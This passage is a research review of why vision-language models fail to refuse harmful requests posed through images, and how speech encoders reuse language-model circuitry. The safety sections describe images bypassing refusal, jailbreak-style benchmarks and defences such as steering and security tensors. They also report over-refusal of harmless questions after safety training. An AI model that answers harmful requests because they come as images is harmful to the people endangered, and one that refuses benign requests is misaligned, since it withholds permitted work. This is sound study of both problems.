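In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran two of these comparisons together. They collected 20,531 pictures of things such as weapons, injuries and insulting gestures, and used LLaVA-NeXT to caption each one. They gave three VLMs either the picture or its caption and asked them to describe the harmful content. They also gave the captions to the text-only models. A judge model classified each response as toxic or not. The table shows how often the models avoided a toxic response, averaged over seven categories.

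| VLM | Text-only model, caption | VLM, caption | VLM, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 33.8% | 33.0% | 0.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 23.5% | 22.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 75.9% | 74.6% | 4.6% |

The VLMs scored almost the same on captions as their text-only models did, so weakened refusal cannot explain the near-zero scores on images. InstructBLIP is the clearest case because its language model stayed frozen during visual training. Its small drop on captions must come from something other than changed weights, such as the prompt format. The similar drops in the other two VLMs may have the same cause.

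A failure to recognize the images is also an unlikely explanation for LLaVA-1.6. A closely related model from the same family, also known as LLaVA-NeXT, had described the content of these images well enough for text-only models to react to it.

The task is an odd test of refusal, however, because describing a photograph of a knife or a glass of beer poses little danger. Two of the three text-only models usually described the captions without objection. Qwen-VL-Chat provides the best evidence because its language model avoided a toxic response to three-quarters of the captions.

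### How far the harm gets

Xiao and colleagues read 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe responses. In 37% of them, the model did not mention the dangerous element in the picture. In the other 63%, the model recognised that element but did not treat it as a safety problem. When asked about "this mechanical item", for example, it identified the item as a firearm and then gave general advice on changing its parts.

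A model can recognise a firearm without recognising that a request is harmful, and some of the requests required inference as well as recognition. The 53.3% safe rate matches the model's score on SIUO, a benchmark in which neither the picture nor the question is harmful alone. The model must work out what the two imply together, and it might fail to do so even if both were text. Replacing each picture with a harmless text description would show how much of the gap comes from the image.

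Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, trained linear classifiers to separate safe from unsafe requests using the hidden state at the last token in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. When a caption replaced the picture, the classifiers were right about 90% of the time in the middle layers. Classifiers trained and tested on requests with the picture itself were right only about 65% of the time, where chance is about 50%. Classifiers trained on captions and tested on pictures labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe.

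The last token is a poor place to measure what they call a distortion of the model's perception of safety, because the model prepares its response there. A harmful request that the model is about to answer will tend to look like a harmless one at that position, whether or not the model has detected the harm. Training the same classifiers at the image positions and at the words of the question would help separate detecting harm from deciding to answer.

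Zou and colleagues also measured how a picture moves the last token's state. With $x_{\text{img}}$ for the state when the request includes the picture and $x_{\text{cap}}$ for the state with the caption instead, the shift is

$$m = x_{\text{img}} - x_{\text{cap}}$$

They compared $m$ with a direction $s$ that points from unsafe text requests to safe ones. The average shift had a cosine with $s$ above 0.7 for requests that the VLM answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. This correlation is ambiguous in the same way, because answering a request may itself produce a state that looks safe.

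Blank images are more informative because the harm is all in the text, so the model can't miss it by misreading a picture. When the researchers paired harmful text with a blank image, the state still moved toward the safe side, so adding image tokens must have interfered with how the model handled the text. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) likewise notes that blank or irrelevant images can lead VLMs to answer requests they would refuse as text alone. It also finds that VLMs whose image and text vectors lie further apart tend to be less safe.

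But pictures do not always make a VLM less safe. On one benchmark, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 49.2% of requests posed as text and 45.4% of those posed with a generated picture. The two rates were also within 5 points of each other in the other four VLMs that Zou and colleagues tested. The picture's effect varied widely by topic. It raised LLaVA's rate from 10.2% to 25.1% for illegal activity but lowered it from 59.6% to 18.8% for malware. Two other image formats raised the average to about 70%.

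### The layers where refusal starts

If image tokens become text-like only late in the network, as some of the studies of text features suggest, refusal may start before the harm is available in a usable form. To find where refusal starts, Xu and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and measured how much each layer $j$ raised the probability of each word $w$:

$$D_j(w) = \log\frac{P_j(w)}{P_{j-1}(w)}$$

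They counted refusal as starting at the first layer where an apology word such as "sorry" rose more than any other word. Attention from the last token to the harmful words in a caption peaked at about the same layers. Blocking that attention at these layers reduced refusal more than blocking it at other layers. The average states for a picture and its caption were much less similar at these layers than CLIP's vectors for the same pair.

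Other researchers located refusal in other ways. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared last-token states for pairs of requests in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. If the language model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests at some layer, two harmless requests should be more similar in their states there than a harmless and a harmful one. For text, this difference appeared at about layer 9 and peaked near layer 20. Requests with harmful pictures showed no clear difference in those layers. Xiao and colleagues instead looked for the layers where adding a text-derived direction raised refusal most, and found them mainly at layers 19–30 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20–48 in Gemma-3-12B.

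In those layers, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text tokens, while image tokens with harmful content received 2.98% of the attention to image tokens. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models attend too little to harmful image content. But an image usually has far more tokens than a question, so even a prominent object may account for a small share of the image tokens. Dividing each percentage by the harmful tokens' share of all text or image tokens would give a fairer comparison.

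LatentLens found those image tokens by matching them to similar words in sentences. In the failed cases, the closest matches for some image tokens were harmful words, so at least some of the dangerous content was present in a text-like form. This favours the explanation that the harmful content does not reach the refusal circuit, though LatentLens does not show that the model uses the content it finds.

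A more direct test of timing would be to copy image states from late layers into earlier ones, as Nikankin and colleagues did for counting and arithmetic. If refusal then rose for harmful images but not for harmless ones, that would indicate that the original states had represented the harm, but in layers too late to trigger refusal.

### Restoring refusal without changing the weights

If the refusal circuit is intact, the right input should activate it. Xu and colleagues added the average state of a caption to every image token at the same layer:

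$$I_j^k \leftarrow I_j^k + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} T_j^i$$

where $I_j^k$ is the state of image token $k$ at layer $j$ and $T_j^i$ is the state of caption token $i$. This raised refusal considerably, most of all in the layers where refusal starts. The VLMs' weights did not change, so they already had circuitry that could refuse on the basis of states at image positions. But the added vector contained the harm in text form, so the result does not show that the picture's own states contained enough information.

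The correction that Zou and colleagues propose has the same limitation. It removes the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction:

$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{img}} - \frac{(x_{\text{img}} - x_{\text{cap}})\cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\,s$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $s$ gives $\hat{x}\cdot s = x_{\text{cap}}\cdot s$, so the correction gives the picture's state the same position along $s$ as the caption's state. It lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe responses from 45.4% to 38.0% for generated pictures and from about 70% to between 40% and 44% for the other two formats. This is causal evidence that the later layers still respond to the text direction when a picture is present. However, the judgment that the request was harmful came from a caption that the model had processed as text.

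*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) also reports that correcting the shift in the language model's states recovers much of its refusal. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that such gains depended on the particular direction in 13 of 15 tests, or 11 after correcting for the number of tests. Telling the models to ignore the image raised refusal only to 14% or 22%, so a VLM cannot easily suppress the interference on instruction.

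Li and colleagues' security tensors are a stronger test because these learned inputs are the same for every picture. One version is a fixed pattern added to the processed image, and the other is a set of 100 or 300 vectors placed between the image tokens and the question. The researchers trained each version on 1,000 examples while keeping the VLM frozen. The examples included 400 harmful pictures paired with refusals, and 400 harmless pictures with similarly worded questions and ordinary answers. The table shows how often each VLM refused harmful requests, with its refusal rate for harmless ones in brackets.

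| VLM | Original | Pattern added to the image | Vectors before the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 24.8% (0.3%) | 84.2% (7.8%) | 81.9% (0.5%) |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 19.0% (0.5%) | 64.5% (5.8%) | 65.6% (1.8%) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.7% (0%) | 49.5% (6.3%) | 52.0% (1.5%) |

A fixed input cannot indicate which pictures are harmful, so the difference must come from the request. Refusal also rose for kinds of harm missing from the training examples, such as privacy violations. In Llama-3.2, the added inputs changed the states for harmful requests much more than for harmless ones, and this difference grew over roughly the same layers, 9 to 20, that distinguish harmful from harmless text.

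This fits reuse of a refusal circuit that image input normally fails to activate. But the questions may have provided some of the signal, since the harmful and harmless test requests came from different datasets. When the researchers left similarly worded harmless examples out of training, the VLMs refused at least 90% of those harmless requests, so learned inputs can easily come to depend on wording. Testing the final learned inputs on new harmless pictures, paired with the same questions as the harmful ones, would show how much these inputs depend on the picture.

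Xiao and colleagues obtained a similar result by adding a direction to the model's internal state. They computed the direction by subtracting the average state for risky picture requests that a model had answered from the average for harmful text that it had refused. Adding it at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 of Gemma-3-12B, just before the layers where refusal is strongest, raised refusal much more for risky requests than for harmless ones. The researchers suggest that the direction makes the model check for danger rather than simply refuse.

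They then adjusted the direction to have less effect on harmless requests, again without changing the VLM. Unsafe responses on SIUO fell from 46.7% to 19.8% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 68.9% to 23.4% in Gemma-3-12B. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70% and from 34% to 61%, respectively, so the models were not just refusing everything. The direction also increased attention to image tokens with harmful content. This supports the idea that these models have the parts needed for refusal but do not normally use them on images.

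*Steering to Say No* (2026) finds that the image still contributes only weakly to refusal when researchers steer a VLM with such methods. It adds a training term to make the steering depend more on what the image shows.

### What visual training does to refusal of text

The caption results suggest that visual training leaves refusal of text intact, but another study found a large loss of refusal. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-2-Chat 7B the standard LLaVA training. They first removed unsafe pictures and text from the data so that the model could not learn harmful answers from them. They also tried adding different kinds of safety training, in some cases to a VLM built on Tulu-2, which has the same architecture. The last column of the table covers harmless questions that sound dangerous, such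 as how to kill a Python process.

| Model | Added safety training | Unsafe: text | Unsafe: images | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat | None | 10.4% | – | 68.0% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat VLM | None | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat VLM | Examples with images, mixed into visual training | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat VLM | Examples with images, after visual training | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |
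| Tulu-2 VLM | None | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
| Tulu-2 VLM | Preferences about text | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
| Tulu-2 VLM | Preferences about images | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

Visual training clearly weakened refusal in these models. Unsafe responses to text rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and in a VLM built on Vicuna they rose from 11.6% to 58.7%. Average performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning and languages stayed at 51.4%, so the training did not damage the language model in general.

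The choice of test may explain part of the conflict with Xu and colleagues. On SorryBench, unsafe responses rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. On WildJailbreak, which includes requests written to get past refusals, they rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. Xu's captions named the harmful content plainly, and a weakened refusal circuit might still respond to such obvious cases. The models also differ. Zou and colleagues cite two other studies that found little loss of safety on text. Running both tests on the same VLMs would show whether the results actually conflict.

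It is also unclear whether the images caused the loss. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusal in text-only models. After filtering, the training data consisted almost entirely of questions with helpful answers, which could teach any model to answer more often. Refusals of harmless questions fell from 68.0% to 19.6%, which fits a general shift toward answering. Training LLaMA-2-Chat on the same conversations with captions in place of the images would show how much the images contributed.

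The researchers froze different groups of layers during visual training to find where the loss occurs. Earlier work had identified layers 6 to 14 as important for recognising harmful text.

| Frozen layers | Unsafe: text | Unsafe: images | Accuracy on visual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0–5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| 6–14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15–31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

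The baseline here is a few points worse than in the first table, and the paper does not explain why. Freezing layers 6 to 14 improved text refusal, while freezing either of the other groups made it slightly worse. This suggests that changes in layers 6 to 14 weakened an existing circuit, which would be modification rather than new circuitry. But text refusal remained far below that of LLaMA-2-Chat, so changes elsewhere must also matter.

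Freezing the same layers barely helped with images. Even if visual training had left refusal of text intact, the VLM would probably still have answered most harmful requests that included pictures, as InstructBLIP did with its language model frozen. Weakened refusal of text therefore seems to be a separate problem from the failure to refuse images.

### Whether safety training builds a new route

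Results with added safety training suggest that refusal of text and refusal of images can change almost independently. Mixing in safety examples with images cut the rate of unsafe responses to images from 96.2% to 3.1% but left the rate for text at 44.8%. Training Tulu-2's VLM on preferences about text lowered the rate for text by 24 points and the rate for images by only 5.

If a single circuit recognised harm in both text and images, improving it for one should have helped more with the other. The VLM may instead have two ways of detecting harm that lead to the same refusal direction, or two largely separate refusal circuits. In the first case, safety training would have connected the detection of harmful images to the existing refusal direction. That connection could count as construction if the base model lacked it on every input, even though the refusal direction was already there. Researchers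 could tell which is true by taking the refusal direction from LLaMA-2-Chat and checking whether the VLM's refusals of images still depend on it.

A third possibility is that training taught the VLM to respond to something simpler than harm, such as the style of the pictures in the safety examples. High refusal of harmless requests would be a sign of this, because a circuit that had learned to recognise harm in images would not make the VLM refuse nearly everything. When the researchers applied the safety examples after visual training, the VLM refused 73.2% of the harmless questions. The problem persists in newer models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites results in which Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 21% of a set of harmless requests before safety training, and 95% after training on the same kind of examples that Lee and colleagues used.

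Another way to restore refusal during training is to make image states resemble text states. Xu and colleagues trained a VLM with an extra loss that pulls a picture's states toward those of its caption, without using examples of refusals. The VLM avoided toxic responses to about 21% of harmful pictures, averaged over the seven categories, compared with 0.9% for LLaVA-1.6 and 33.8% for its text-only model on captions. This suggests that existing refusal circuitry can handle images once their states are close enough to those of text. But the VLM also received a related text retrieved for each picture, and some of the texts available for retrieval were harmful. Without the retrieved text, the VLM still did better than LLaVA-1.5, but by a smaller margin.

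### Removing unsafe features from PaliGemma 2

Batra and colleagues took the opposite approach and looked for features behind unsafe responses. In PaliGemma 2, they used MMDiff, their method for finding features whose directions changed after visual training. This time they selected features that fired more often on harmful requests from VLSBench, a benchmark in which the text alone does not reveal the harm. They removed one feature at a time from the text positions and used a judge model to assess whether each response engaged with the unsafe action. The table lists the most effective feature in each category, with changes in percentage points.

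| Category | Layer | Unsafe responses | Accuracy on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 21 | −28.1 | +0.9 |
| Erotic | 23 | −26.6 | −0.7 |
| Privacy | 17 | −26.0 | −0.1 |
| Violent | 13 | −24.4 | −0.1 |
| Hate | 9 | −21.1 | −0.8 |
| Illegal activity | 7 | −18.0 | +0.7 |

Across all 1,061 candidates, removing a feature lowered unsafe responses by an average of 9.7 points and barely changed accuracy on general questions. Batra and colleagues conclude that the features allow targeted control of unsafe behaviour.

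These features are unlikely to be a refusal mechanism, because removing them made PaliGemma 2 respond less harmfully. Removing the direction that drives refusal in a chat model has a different effect: the model refuses less. PaliGemma 2 may not have much of a refusal circuit, since its developers started from Gemma 2 weights that had no chat training.

The features could instead represent the harmful topic or help the model carry out the request. If PaliGemma 2 can no longer represent self-harm, it may give a vague or irrelevant answer, which the judge would count as safe because it does not engage with the unsafe action. Batra and colleagues acknowledge that removing a minority of the candidate features caused the model's output to collapse rather than become a refusal, which would also lower the rate of unsafe responses. They say they need a separate filter to exclude these features.

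The checks on side effects would miss a narrower loss of ability. The general questions need only a yes or no answer and are rarely about dangerous subjects. A second check, on 100 harmless requests, measured whether removing a feature caused new unsafe responses, but not whether the answers remained useful.

To distinguish refusal from inability, it would also help to measure what share of responses decline the request, rather than just being harmless, and how accurately the model answers innocent questions about the same pictures, such as what object a person is holding. If the model declined the harmful requests after the feature was removed but still described the pictures correctly, the removal would have uncovered an ability to refuse. If its descriptions also became worse, the feature was probably part of how the model understood the picture or the request, and removing it would reveal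 little about refusal.

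## Speech and audio encoders attached to language models

Developers can attach an audio encoder to a language model much as they attach an image encoder. Speech is useful to compare with images because a transcript captures most of it. If someone asks aloud which country the Eiffel Tower is in, the recording contains the same words as the typed question. If the encoder and projector recover those words, the language model can do a task it already learned from text. A transcript leaves out the speaker's tone and identity, and sounds such as a dog's bark, so the model needs another way to handle them.

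### From a recording to audio tokens

Fathullah, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models with Speech Recognition Abilities*, attached a small audio encoder to LLaMA-7B, a text-only model. They first trained the encoder to recognise speech on its own. It produces one vector of 512 numbers for every 80 milliseconds of sound, so a ten-second recording becomes 125 vectors, several times as many as the tokens in its transcript. To shorten the sequence, the researchers joined $n$ neighbouring vectors end to end and projected the result into LLaMA's input space:

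$$a_k = W\,[\,z_{n(k-1)+1};\ \dots;\ z_{nk}\,]$$

Here $z_i$ is the encoder's $i$-th vector, $W$ is a matrix with 4,096 rows and $512n$ columns, and $a_k$ is the $k$-th audio token. With $n = 3$, the ten-second recording becomes about 42 audio tokens, which go before the text tokens.

Other models shorten the sequence by different amounts. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists 40 milliseconds of sound per audio token for Qwen2-Audio, 80 for Phi-4-Multimodal and 340 for SALMONN. SALMONN's projector is a Q-Former, a small network that uses learned queries to collect information from each stretch of sound.

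Fathullah and colleagues tried up to 960 milliseconds of audio per input vector, long enough to cover several written tokens. The word error rate rose only from 9.7% at 80 milliseconds to 11.1% at 960. LLaMA could therefore extract several words from one input vector, which ordinary text never requires. But the researchers also tuned LLaMA's attention weights with LoRA in these versions, so the result does not show whether the original weights could do this.

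### Speech recognition with a frozen language model

The usual measure of transcription is the word error rate:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substituted, missing and added words, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. Fathullah and colleagues tested one system on audiobooks in eight languages, with LLaMA either frozen or tuned with LoRA. A higher LoRA rank means more trainable weights.

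| LLaMA-7B, 240 ms per token | Average error | English | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 10.9% | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10.5% | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 9.7% | 6.3% | 15.0% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 15.3% |

The version with LLaMA frozen made fewer errors on average than earlier systems trained separately for each language, which had an average error rate of 11.8%. It reused LLaMA's weights unchanged, but the encoder may account for most of its performance. The encoder could already recognise speech, and the researchers trained it further by passing gradients through the frozen model, as Tsimpoukelli and colleagues did with images. The researchers suggest that LLaMA only has to clean up and repeat what the encoder supplies. In an English example, matching audio tokens to text tokens by similarity put them in the same order, which supports this account.

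The language model also seems to contribute to accuracy. With the same encoder design, replacing a 560-million-parameter language model with a 7.1-billion-parameter one from the same family lowered the average error from 11.7% to 10.4%.

Tuning LLaMA helped, but it may not have built circuitry specific to speech. Doubling the encoder from 18 to 36 layers, with LoRA at rank 8, also lowered the error to 9.7%. Tuning the language model and enlarging the encoder may both have compensated for the same weakness in the audio tokens.

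A frozen language model can do more than transcribe speech. *AudioChatLlama* (2023) describes a system that accepts spoken prompts in place of written ones and can hold a conversation. Kang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Frozen Large Language Models Can Perceive Paralinguistic Aspects of Speech*, explain that such systems train the encoder to produce audio tokens that make the frozen model respond as it would to the transcript. This training explicitly rewards using the model's existing machinery for text.

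### Reading the audio tokens

Ògúnrèmí and colleagues looked up the vocabulary word closest to each audio token as it enters the language model. With $q$ for the audio token, $E_i$ for the vector of word $i$ and $m$ for the average word vector, the closest word is

$$\arg\max_i \cos(q - m,\; E_i - m)$$

In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, the words closest to the speech representations often gave the meaning in English, even when the speaker used another language. For the French sentence "il est mort à osaka mardi" (he died in Osaka on Tuesday), the closest words included "him", "die" and "Sunday". In Phi-4-Multimodal, the closest words more often matched the sound of the speech. For the French word "mari" (husband), they included "aris" and "ari".

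The difference probably comes from the encoders. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use Whisper, a speech recogniser whose training included translation into English, while Phi-4-Multimodal's encoder was trained only to transcribe. If the encoders do explain the difference, translation into English happens largely before the language model's first layer and provides little evidence about the language model's circuitry.

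The method could account for at most about half of the spoken words, depending on the model and language. It also favours models with short audio tokens, because a single match is enough to count a word as transcribed. A 400-millisecond word has about ten tokens in Qwen2-Audio and one or two in SALMONN, which may partly explain why Qwen2-Audio seemed to transcribe more words than SALMONN.

*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) examines the internals of a different kind of model in more depth. These models convert speech into a sequence of sound codes, treat the codes as additional vocabulary tokens, and predict the next token, whether it is text or sound. Some of their training data switches between speech and text mid-sentence, but they were not trained to transcribe.

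The logit lens nevertheless recovered the spoken words. In a model built from Llama 3.2, it decoded states at the speech positions mostly as sound codes in layers 0–2, as text in layers 2–25, and as sound codes again in the last layers. The words appeared gradually. Partway through "Pakistan", for example, the top word was "pack". After the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the lens decoded the model's states as "London".

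The study also varied how the model was trained, which makes it one of the few with a control for text training. The table shows how often the word being spoken ranked among the top ten text tokens in any layer.

| Starting point | Training data | Spoken word found |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only Llama 3.2 | Speech, text and one-third mixed sentences | 48.8% |
| Text-only Llama 3.2 | Speech, text and two-thirds mixed sentences | 49.1% |
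| Text-only Llama 3.2 | Speech, text and five-sixths mixed sentences | 2.7% |
| Text-only Llama 3.2 | Speech and text, no mixed sentences | 3.8% |
| Text-only Llama 3.2 | Speech only | 0.2% |
| Random weights | Speech, text and one-third mixed sentences | 2.2% |
| Random weights | Speech and text, no mixed sentences | 5.8% |

Text pretraining and mixed sentences were both necessary for a strong effect. This suggests that the model reuses its text representations of words but has to learn to map sound codes to them. The mapping may require new circuitry, because the original Llama had no sound codes in its vocabulary. It might instead adapt existing circuitry that assembles words from pieces, which a text model needs whenever its tokenizer splits a word.

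The comparison with random weights is confounded because those models had also read far less text, so they may have lacked good representations of words in general. The low figure for five-sixths mixed sentences shows that text pretraining and mixing do not guarantee the effect. The researchers' models tended to complete more spoken facts correctly when their transcripts were more readable (a rank correlation of 0.70). But Sternberg and colleagues did not intervene on the transcripts, so they could not tell whether the models use them.

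### A transcriber followed by a text model

If a speech model mainly recovers words and passes them to text circuitry, it should behave like a cascade, a system that transcribes the speech and gives the transcript to a language model. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) tested this by pairing Whisper with the language model inside each speech model. The prediction applies when the recording adds nothing useful to the transcript:

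$$I(A; Y \mid T) \approx 0$$

where $A$ is the recording, $T$ the transcript, $Y$ the right answer and $I$ the information that the recording provides about the answer once the transcript is known.

Ultravox, which attaches speech to a frozen Llama 3.1 8B, came close to this prediction. Its answers agreed with the matching cascade's at 0.93 for news topics, 0.78 for commonsense questions and 0.75 for sentiment (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In 81% of these shared errors, the transcript was correct, so the mistake came from how the language model processed the words.

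The shared errors are good evidence of reuse. They also suggest that Ultravox loses little by receiving a question as speech, and its error rate on commonsense questions did not differ significantly from the cascade's. That comparison does not measure any loss from transcription mistakes, which a correctly typed question would avoid. Sternberg and colleagues cite research that attributes part of the gap between spoken and written questions to redundant speech tokens, which spread the model's attention too widely.

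Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, at 0.54 to 0.85 on the same kinds of task. It answered only 8.2% of the trivia questions correctly, compared with 37.5% for Ultravox. Billa attributes the low score to weak factual recall in the underlying language model, but doesn't report that model's trivia score when it is given transcripts, so the audio input could also be responsible.

Billa removed text information from the speech models' hidden states to test whether the models need it. The method, LEACE, finds the directions that predict a label and removes them. Billa used the first word of each recording as the label and applied LEACE at nine layers. The table shows Ultravox's accuracy.

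| Removed from the hidden states | News topic (4 options) | Sentiment (2 options) | Emotion (7 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 86.1% | 40.8% |
| Text directions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random directions, same number | 78.9% | 84.6% | 18.9% |
| Pitch and energy | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.7% |

Billa concludes that the text representations are causally necessary. But guessing between two options would score about 50%, so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. Billa removed word information both while the model processed the speech and while it wrote its response, and removing it during writing might break any language model. Removing it only at the audio positions would separate the effect on understanding the speech from the effect on writing the answer.

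A second experiment suggests that the idea of an internal transcript shouldn't be taken too literally. Billa decoded words from Ultravox's last layer at the audio positions and gave them to another copy of Llama. The copy's agreement with Ultravox was 0.94 on news topics but only 0.14 on sentiment and 0.25 on commonsense questions. A few keywords can identify a news topic, while a missed "not" can reverse the sentiment. The last layer may also be a poor place to look for the transcript, because a language model's final states normally predict the next word instead of representing the current one.

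### The same attention heads for speech and text

None of these tests identifies which parts of the text-only model the speech model uses. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, compared attention heads directly. Each recording contained short passages read by six people in turn, and the model had to describe what one of them talked about. For each head, Das measured $M_{q,s}$, the attention from the end of the prompt to passage $s$ when the question was about passage $q$, and computed

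$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{q=1}^{6}\frac{M_{q,q}}{\sum_{s=1}^{6} M_{q,s}}$$

A head scores highly if its attention to the audio moves to whichever passage the question is about. Das then ranked the heads of a text-only model on a written version of the task and compared the top 100 heads from each ranking. To test the heads, he increased their attention to a chosen passage and decreased it to the others. The last three columns show how often the speech model then described the chosen passage.

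| Speech model | Shared heads out of 100 | Expected by chance | Heads chosen on speech | Heads chosen on text | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 66 | 24.5 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 12.5% |
| Ultravox | 71 | 19.9 | 99.0% | 85.0% | 45.0% |
| SALMONN | 74 | 19.5 | 90.7% | 80.8% | 15.0% |

Attention heads chosen using only text could control which part of a recording the speech model described. Studies of images usually did not include this test. In Ultravox, the text and speech models also have identical language-model weights, so this is strong evidence that the same heads can select a passage in either text or audio.

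The evidence is weaker for the other two models. LoRA tuning changed SALMONN's language model, so a shared head has the same position but not exactly the same weights. For Qwen2-Audio, Das used a related text-only model because no text-only version of its jointly trained language model was available. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues instead describe Qwen2-Audio's language model as frozen, which would change how to interpret any difference from the original.

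The intervention is also better evidence of what the heads can do than of what they normally do. Without it, the speech models described the right passage on only 6% to 16% of trials, no better than guessing. When the intervention in Ultravox was strong enough to give nearly perfect control, only about 17% of the extra attention to the chosen passage came from the other passages. The rest came from the written prompt and from the start of the sequence, where models often place attention that has no other use.

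It is also unclear whether being shared makes a head effective. Random groups of the same size, drawn from the 100 speech-selected heads, worked almost as well as the shared heads in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, and better in SALMONN. The passages also came in a fixed order, separated by silence, so a head could find the third speaker without distinguishing anyone's voice.

Cho and colleagues found components in Ultravox that matter for processing speech but not for written text. Speech training cannot have built them, because Llama, Ultravox's language model, was frozen.

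Speech research seems to lack a feature-by-feature comparison with the base model like those done for LLaVA-MORE and PaliGemma 2. *AR&D* (2026) describes how to find and name features with an SAE, but trains the SAE only on the speech model's own hidden states.

### Tone, voice and other sounds

Tone is a better test of new circuitry because the language model cannot get it from the words alone. In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to find when audio models determine a speaker's gender, language and emotion, or which animal made a sound. They read the state at the last word of prompts such as "The speaker's emotion is". For each layer $\ell$, they measured the accuracy $I_\ell$ of the highest-ranked label and took an average of the layers that did clearly better than chance:

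$$\ell^* = \frac{\sum_\ell s_\ell\,\ell}{\sum_\ell s_\ell}, \qquad s_\ell = \max\!\left(0,\; I_\ell - \frac{1.2}{|Y|}\right)$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of possible labels.

| Attribute | Qwen2-Audio: layer | Qwen2-Audio: accuracy | DeSTA2: layer | DeSTA2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 24.4 | 86.2% | 23.9 | 85.0% |
| Animal | 28.2 | 88.8% | 27.5 | 18.7% |
| Language | 28.6 | 90.5% | 26.2 | 91.5% |
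| Emotion | 29.9 | 64.4% | 28.8 | 33.5% |

Emotion appeared latest in both models. The exact layer numbers are less informative, because the logit lens favours late layers and the researchers read only the position where the answer begins. Blocking that position from attending to the audio usually lowered accuracy, so the models collect these attributes directly from the audio tokens, much as Qwen3-VL normally does when it names an object in a picture.

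Other studies suggest that information about tone reaches the language model but has little effect on its answers. Billa could still estimate pitch and energy from the last layer of Ultravox. Removing the information about both lowered the model's accuracy on emotions by only 3.1 points, less than removing a larger set of random directions did. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) separates models that judge tone mostly by the words from models that respond to how the speech sounds. *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* introduces 2,000 recordings in which the words contradict the voice, and reports that models tend to follow the words.

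Patching gives some idea of where tone could affect the answer. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) swapped hidden states between recordings that differed in emotion or in whether a sentence sounded like a question. Swapping the state at the answer position in layer 26 of a Qwen model changed the output, while the same swap in layer 1 had almost no effect. The layer 1 result is unsurprising, because little information from the recording can have reached the answer position by that layer.

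Training can make models respond more to tone. In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified layers that handle tone and layers that handle meaning, then tuned only selected layers. Combined with an added classification objective, this worked better than tuning every layer. The result is consistent with training modifying existing layers, but without a comparison with the text-only model, it doesn't rule out new components.

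Kang and colleagues showed that a language model can respond to a speaker's emotion without any change to its weights. Llama 3 8B already responds differently to written text if the prompt states the speaker's emotion. They generated responses to transcripts labelled with one of 15 styles, such as happy or sarcastic, and trained the audio encoder to make the frozen Llama give the same responses to the recordings. They then added training on describing the recording and naming the style. A larger Llama model rated how well each response took account of the speaker's emotion.

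| Encoder training | Emotion rating (1–10) | Llama names the style | Linear classifier names the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only, no further tuning | 4.1 | 20.5% | 25.1% |
| Words only, tuned on the same recordings | 5.6 | 13.9% | 31.2% |
| Responses that fit the style | 7.6 | 41.3% | 68.2% |
| The same, plus descriptions | 7.5 | 60.0% | 73.2% |
| The same, plus naming the style | 7.5 | 81.5% | 78.4% |

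The classifier took the audio tokens as input before they entered Llama, so the encoder had learned to recognise the styles and represent them in a usable form. The adapted system then reused Llama's existing ability to respond to those styles.

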